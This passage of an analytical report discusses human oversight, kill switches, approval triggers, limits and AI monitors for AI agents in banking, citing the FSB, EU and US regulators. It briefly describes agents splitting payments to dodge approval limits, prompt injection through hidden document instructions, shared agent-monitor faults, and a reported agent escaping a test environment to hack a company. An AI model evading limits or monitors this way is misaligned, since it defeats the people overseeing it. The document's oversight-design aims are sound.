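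US bank examiners now ask about many of these arrangements. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on three people with knowledge of the matter, that AI has become a topic in every routine examination by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has put on its models, how it organises human review, which people or roles can step in when a system fails, and whether it has a kill switch and a documented backup plan.

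So far the agencies are mostly gathering facts and haven't prescribed particular practices. Their April 2026 update to the guidance on models doesn't cover generative AI or agents. A bank without a kill switch would therefore not break any specific AI rule, though examiners can still apply older standards on models, suppliers and consumer protection.

A kill switch is useful only if the bank can keep operating after someone uses it. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium warned in February 2026 that switching off one system could hold up payments across the financial system. The Financial Stability Board suggests a more gradual approach, in which people take over a system's work in stages. But that requires enough trained people, and a bank that has cut its back office may not have them. An examiner would learn more from watching a practice shutdown than from reading the backup plan,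 because the practice would show how long the shutdown took and how many customers had to wait.

European officials have been more specific about human oversight. Merkeviciute wants humans to check the results when a bank uses AI to assess credit. Her colleague Alain Otaegui wants a minimum level of human involvement even in identity checks. Neither official said how many people this requires, so a bank could meet the expectation with one employee or a whole department.

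### Why conflicting demands lead to paper compliance

Sociologists have long studied organisations that can't do everything outsiders expect of them. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders consider them proper, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, an organisation tends to keep it officially but work without it day to day. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling", and it results in compliance that exists only on paper. They also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between official procedure and daily work.

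Christine Oliver pointed out in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) that organisations have other choices. She described five, and firms and officials facing demands for both automation and oversight have tried something like each.

| Oliver's term | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Complies | A bank postpones a trading model that did badly in tests |
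| Compromise | Meets part of the demand or bargains over it | Analysts approve fraud rules but not individual payments |
| Avoidance | Hides the gap or escapes the rule's reach | TD Bank limited what its software monitored |
| Defiance | Openly disputes or rejects the demand | A US Agriculture Department manager said the government could no longer afford a human in the loop |
| Manipulation | Tries to change the demand, including by ordinary lobbying | Banks press regulators to put less weight on validating each model |

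Oliver classifies paper compliance as a type of avoidance. She expected organisations to resist more when they answer to several authorities that want different things, and to comply more when the law strongly enforces a demand.

Both theories help explain why firms so often weaken the human check rather than miss a deadline. A late payment or a growing backlog is visible the same day, while a careless review may never be noticed. A manager with too few staff can therefore keep work on schedule by letting reviews get shorter, and may never think of this as breaking a rule.

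### What audits and interviews have found

The evidence from firms fits this explanation fairly well. The reviews of UK trading firms and US airlines both suggest that firms are better at installing equipment than at maintaining human skill and attention, which are harder to see and measure.

One case in the interviews by Bosch and colleagues comes close to paper compliance. A retail bank requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. Yet its engineering lead described a "significant issue" with staff who copy AI-generated content into their work, leaving no trace of where it came from. The bank may apply its policy faithfully to every system it knows about, but it can't ensure that anyone reviews content it can't trace. This is one person's account, and it doesn't suggest that managers intended to deceive anyone.

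Another interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles, described engineers who gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the required tests. In a controlled trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle. Its automatic kill switch stopped it even though the engineers had skipped a sound testing procedure.

Other firms do more than comply on paper. The bank that postponed its trading model gave up an expected improvement because of its own tests. Commonwealth Bank has a commercial reason to take its fraud rules seriously, because banks often have to refund customers for card fraud. Its incentive to prevent wrongly blocked payments is probably weaker, since the customer bears much of the inconvenience. Supervisors should therefore look most closely at mistakes that cost the firm little.

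This evidence doesn't show how common each response is, because regulators tend to investigate firms that are already in trouble, while the Financial Stability Board's case studies mostly describe projects that went well. For a fairer test, inspectors could visit randomly chosen firms, plant the same known errors in each firm's work, and count how many the reviewers catch.

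## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Software that scores mammograms does one job, and its designers know what form every output will take. An AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. One task can contain hundreds of small decisions that nobody can list in full beforehand, which makes it harder to satisfy demands for both more automation and more human oversight. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

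### Approving every step

Suppose a bank's AI agent opens accounts for new business customers. It looks up each company, checks who owns it, asks for missing documents and fills in the bank's records. The whole process takes 200 steps. The agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The chance of a run without mistakes is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps.

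| Reliability of each step | Runs without errors | Average errors per run |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

An agent that looks excellent on single steps can therefore make a mistake in most of its runs. Not all of those 87% of runs would fail, because many mistakes are harmless and agents sometimes notice and correct their own. Errors also tend to cluster in practice. For example, an agent that misreads a company's name at the start may repeat the mistake to the end. Clustering would leave more runs free of errors, but the remaining runs would each contain more of them.

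If an employee spent 30 seconds approving each step, a single run would take 100 minutes of their time. Someone with seven useful hours a day could supervise four runs, and might finish sooner by opening the accounts without the agent.

The employee would also miss some errors. Only one step in 100 is wrong, and when tools were that rare in the visual-search experiment, volunteers missed 30% of them. An employee who also missed 30% would spend 100 minutes reviewing each run and raise the share of error-free runs from 13% to only 55%.

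It makes more sense to check only the steps that are hard to undo. Suppose there are ten of these, such as activating the account or raising its payment limit, and the employee spends two minutes on each. Without review, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. An employee who catches 90% of errors cuts this to about 1%, and can supervise 21 runs a day instead of four. The other 190 steps will still contain about two errors per run, so the bank must be able to find and correct those later. It must also know which ten steps are hard to undo, which is difficult when the agent chooses its own steps.

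### What the Financial Stability Board changed

The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 accepted that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. It noted that an agent may go wrong at any of hundreds of intermediate steps, and that some errors may appear only in live use. It also suggested that people approve high-risk actions and any step outside the scope they originally set. These two positions are compatible only if such actions are rare enough for people to review properly.

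The draft was most specific about money. A firm could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, block the agent from payment systems so that a person has to send the money, and record every transaction. It could also look for signs that an agent is drifting from its task, such as opening customer records it doesn't need.

More than 120 organisations and individuals replied, most of them financial firms, trade associations and technology suppliers (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents banks and other large firms in the capital markets, supported the draft overall but asked the board not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that automated controls and independent tests may work better for low-risk uses than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by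 whether it works, "rather than whether a human review step formally exists".

The association's members would save money if supervisors accepted fewer manual reviews, but its proposed test is good. Applied strictly, the test would count against many existing arrangements, including approvals that take a second or two. The association was less demanding about who should answer for mistakes. It asked for clear accountability "at the firm level", whereas the draft held individuals accountable too. If only the firm is accountable, it may be that nobody in particular has to understand the agent.

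Some smaller respondents asked how anyone would know whether the controls were working. ÆQUOM, a governance consultancy, pointed to the gap between the oversight firms claim and the oversight they can prove. Certavixx Technologies warned of frameworks that are "adopted in policy and absent in operation", which is close to what sociologists call decoupling. It proposed that firms document the case for a high-risk system before launch, retest it after defined changes, and keep evidence that each control operated. Companies that sell such services would profit from this advice, but TD Bank's yearly assessments show why a firm's own description of its controls isn't enough.

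The final guidance appeared on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune, the board strengthened its advice on agents because of the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they pose. It asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

A clear trigger is better than a general instruction to involve people in important decisions, because a supervisor can check whether the trigger worked. If the agent judges whether an action is risky, an agent that has misunderstood its task may also fail to see that it needs approval. Separate software should therefore apply the trigger, using facts such as the amount of money, the type of record or whether the action can be reversed. Firms can also set triggers so high that nothing reaches them, as Citigroup did with its block on orders in individual stocks. A supervisor could detect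 this by asking how often each trigger stopped an agent in the past year.

The board also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their staff procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase GFMA had objected to. In the final text, the board warns instead that agents don't reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The change is sensible. Managers can give employees brief instructions because employees understand much that nobody has written down. A clerk told to clear the complaints backlog by Friday knows that closing complaints unread doesn't count, but an agent judged by the number of open complaints might close them unread. An agent also can't be sued or lose its licence, so threats that restrain a dishonest employee may have no effect on it.

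Some staff procedures still make sense for agents, even though agents are not colleagues. These include giving each agent its own identity, restricting its access and requiring two people to approve a large payment.

The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Skadden expects it to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank that ignores the guidance may therefore have to explain why.

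### How other rules treat agents

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. Organisations that use the systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. But for most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

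An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Banks will probably start using many agents before the duties apply, and redesigning them later may be expensive.

The act also classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, which suits a credit-scoring system much better than an agent that can do almost any office task. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that detects financial fraud isn't. If a bank uses a general-purpose agent to assess mortgage applicants, the bank can take on the supplier's legal duties, including designing the system for oversight. Yet the bank may have had no part in designing the agent and be unable to change the model inside it.

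Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and which tools it can use, and to decide when a person must approve an action, especially one that is irreversible or has serious consequences. It also recommends checking over time whether the approval process still works, because people may start to approve requests out of habit. This approach is close to the Financial Stability Board's, and it also leaves each organisation to decide which actions are serious.

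American banks have less direction from their regulators, whose April 2026 guidance on models leaves out agents. This gives banks room to experiment while the technology is changing quickly. But a bank can't tell in advance which arrangement an examiner will accept, so a careful bank may hold back while a bolder one goes ahead with very little control.

### How people supervise agents

The best public data on how people oversee AI agents come from software development. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

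Many people therefore seem to move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight as they gain experience. They may interrupt the agent more because they have learned to recognise signs of trouble, which would be reassuring. They may also interrupt more because they no longer correct it when it asks for approval, or because they give it harder tasks. The figures don't show whether they interrupted in time or how many mistakes they missed.

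Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of the coding agent's requests for permission. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. In the account-opening example, 99% of the steps are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests investigating staff who always approve what an agent recommends. That is a reasonable place to start, but a firm also needs to plant wrong requests, as an insurer can with its clinicians, and block them from taking effect even if they are approved.

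Developers are also in an unusually good position to supervise an agent. They can run the code to see whether it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't, and they usually suffer from the mistakes themselves. An employee whose agent writes to customers can't take back a letter and may never learn that it was wrong. Supervising agents in a similar way could do far more harm in a bank or a benefits office.

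The more work an agent can do without help, the less its supervisor knows about that work when the agent does need help. Like a pilot who wakes during an emergency, someone who steps in after an agent has worked alone for 40 minutes has to find out what the agent has done before deciding what to change.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Limits set in advance were the best protection in automated trading, and firms can use them for agents too. One such limit is "least privilege", a basic rule in computer security that gives a system only the access it needs for its task. For example, an agent that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need access to customers' balances, and if it has none, nobody has to monitor whether it misuses them.

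Limits on single actions are easy to get round, even without bad intent. Suppose staff must approve every payment above €10,000, and an agent has to settle an invoice for €27,000. If the payment system holds up the first attempt, the agent may try three payments of €9,000. A limit on the total paid to each recipient per day would stop this, but the people setting the limits have to anticipate the problem.

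Two permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent may need to read customer files and send emails, but if it reads a file before sending an email, it can send that file to a stranger. Criminals can cause this by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read. A firm can reduce the risk by requiring approval whenever an agent that has read private data tries to send something outside the firm. Staff will then have to approve many harmless emails, so the firm has to balance the risk of a leak against the risk of alert fatigue.

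Unlike trading software, an agent may also treat a limit as an obstacle to completing its task and look for a way around it. Knight Capital's program was faulty, but it had no goal that a limit could block. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, The Express Tribune reports. A written instruction to stay within limits is therefore weak protection. The limits need to be in separate software that the agent can't change, and testers should try to get an agent past them before the firm relies on them.

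Limits can't prevent some kinds of harm. An agent that writes to customers might promise a refund the bank doesn't owe, or give bad advice about a pension, in a message that stays within every limit on length and recipients. A firm can have the agent choose from approved wording, or have a person read the messages that matter most, but both make the agent less useful. An agent restricted to three tools and a fixed set of replies is close to ordinary software, which may be all the firm needs.

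### Stopping an agent

OpenAI (2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI introduced the system for its own research and training, where models may behave in ways nobody has seen before. Few firms publish such a figure, and others can compare their own times with it.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 17 more actions in that time, and 1,000 such agents would take about 17,500. That would be tolerable if they were summarising documents but not if they were sending payments. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. If staff took ten minutes to notice a problem, each agent would take 300 actions before the order and about 17 after it, so the firm would gain much more by noticing problems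 sooner than by making the switch faster.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new problems. A trading firm's kill switch cancels orders that haven't yet gone through, which usually leaves the firm in a known position. An agent moving a customer to a new type of account might stop after closing the old one but before opening the new one. The firm therefore needs to decide in advance where each task can safely stop, and to record completed steps so that somebody can finish the task or reverse it. The Financial Stability Board warns that reversing an agent's actions can be difficult or even impossible.

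The switch must also stop everything the agent has started. An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents or schedule work for later, and that work may continue after the original agent has stopped. Giving each agent its own documented identity, as the board's draft suggests, would help a firm find this work. A practice shutdown would show whether the firm had missed any.

### Workload and practice

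A daily cap on approvals, like the American limit on cervical slides, would also help with AI agents. In the account-opening example, an employee who makes ten two-minute checks per run can supervise 21 runs a day. If the bank assigned them 60 runs, they would have 42 seconds per check. With a legal or internal cap, the bank would have to hire more people or run fewer agents.

Slides are similar to one another, so a cap is easier to define for them than for requests from agents. One request may concern a change of address and the next a 30-page contract. A firm could weight requests differently, as the American regulator did for slides that a machine had partly checked. But the firm could also meet the cap by reclassifying risky steps as routine, so that fewer requests reach a person. A supervisor would need to check changes to the list of steps requiring approval as well as the number of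 approvals.

Aviation's lesson that people lose skills they don't use applies at least as strongly to people who oversee AI agents. To judge an agent's credit memo, an employee has to know how to write one. A bank could have its analysts write one memo in 20 without the agent, then compare it with the agent's memo from the same file. The analysts would stay in practice, and the bank would learn how often the agent is wrong without relying on people who have already seen its answer.

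Airlines know which manoeuvres a pilot must be able to perform, and pilots practise them in a simulator. But the supervisor of a general agent may oversee coding in the morning and contract review in the afternoon, and nobody can stay expert in everything an agent can do. This is a good reason to assign supervisors by subject, so that a lawyer oversees legal work whichever agent does it. Assigning them by subject doesn't help when an agent does something nobody in the firm could do, such as comparing a million records overnight, so the firm has to test the results instead.

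A good record of the agent's work would also help supervisors when they take over. The board's draft recommends recording the tools an agent uses and its reasoning at each decision point. The record of tools is more reliable, because an agent's written explanation may not match what produced its action. GFMA says it is unclear whether such explanations should count as making a system explainable for regulators.

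### Trials before substitution

The Swedish breast-screening trial tested one system on one narrow task, and a trial like that is much harder to run for an agent. Testing an agent on invoices doesn't show how well it would handle complaints, so a firm needs separate evidence for each task. The board's draft describes banks that already work this way: they review an agent, approve it for use within defined limits and record those limits in a central register.

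Agents also change too often for a slow trial. According to the draft, a supplier may replace the model inside an agent without enough notice, and the firm may be unable to go back to the old one. An agent's model would probably be replaced several times during a trial as long as the Swedish one. A firm can ask for guaranteed notice of changes in its contract, but GFMA points out that banks often have little bargaining power with the big AI companies.

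Faster tests can replace part of a long trial. To be 95% confident that an agent fails seriously in fewer than one run in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 test runs in a row without a serious failure. People would take months to do that much work, but an agent could repeat it after every update. The tests have to resemble the real work, though, and somebody or something has to recognise failures. Failures are fairly easy to recognise in a program that either works or doesn't, and much harder in financial advice whose results appear years later.

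Even thorough tests leave out situations that nobody has imagined. Better test environments can keep an agent's mistakes away from the public during testing, but they won't stop agents from pursuing goals in ways their operators didn't foresee, as Scientific American observes. GFMA accepts that approval before launch isn't enough for systems whose abilities may change afterwards, and asks for continuous monitoring during use. So a firm should introduce an agent gradually, starting with a few cases and more human checks than it expects to need, and remove checks only as results come in. It should also decide beforehand which results would make it restore the checks.

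### Software that monitors agents

If people can't watch every step, other software will have to do most of the monitoring. The Financial Stability Board's draft acknowledges that the monitor may need to be another AI agent. A monitor can examine every action as it happens, stop the clearly dangerous ones and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

Suppose the bank runs its account-opening agent 1,000 times a day, producing 200,000 steps, 2,000 of them wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the wrong steps and mistakenly flags 1% of the right ones raises 3,780 alerts, slightly less than half of them real. At two minutes per alert, the bank needs 18 reviewers, compared with about 238 to approve every step. The alerts are also worth reading, because a far larger share of them are real than in typical anti-money-laundering work.

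But the monitor misses 200 wrong steps a day, and no person sees them. If those errors were scattered at random, the bank could accept a known error rate and look for the errors by sampling. They are more worrying if the agent and the monitor share a fault. If both misread the same kind of foreign company document, every customer with that kind of document would get the wrong result. A criminal who finds a text that misleads both could use it repeatedly. The bank's reports would still show 90%, because ordinary test cases include few that expose the shared fault.

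Buying the monitor from a different supplier helps only if the monitor differs from the agent in how it works. The board notes that a few companies provide most of the underlying models, so two products with different names may contain the same one. Its advice on testing is that a comparison is most helpful when the other system uses different data or a different method. The same applies to a monitor, which could, for example, check only the agent's actions and the resulting account records, without reading the agent's explanation or the documents that may have misled it. Simple rules can also catch some errors that two AI systems both miss. For example, a program that compares the owner's date of birth in two databases doesn't use the documents, so their wording can't affect its result.

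People still need to check the monitor. They can insert errors of many kinds, including ones collected from real failures elsewhere, and count how many it finds. They can also read a random sample of the runs in which it raised no alarm. If 1,000 runs a day produce 200 missed errors, a sample of 20 runs should contain about four. Reading all 200 steps of those 20 runs at 30 seconds a step would take more than 33 hours a day, so the bank would need five people for this alone.
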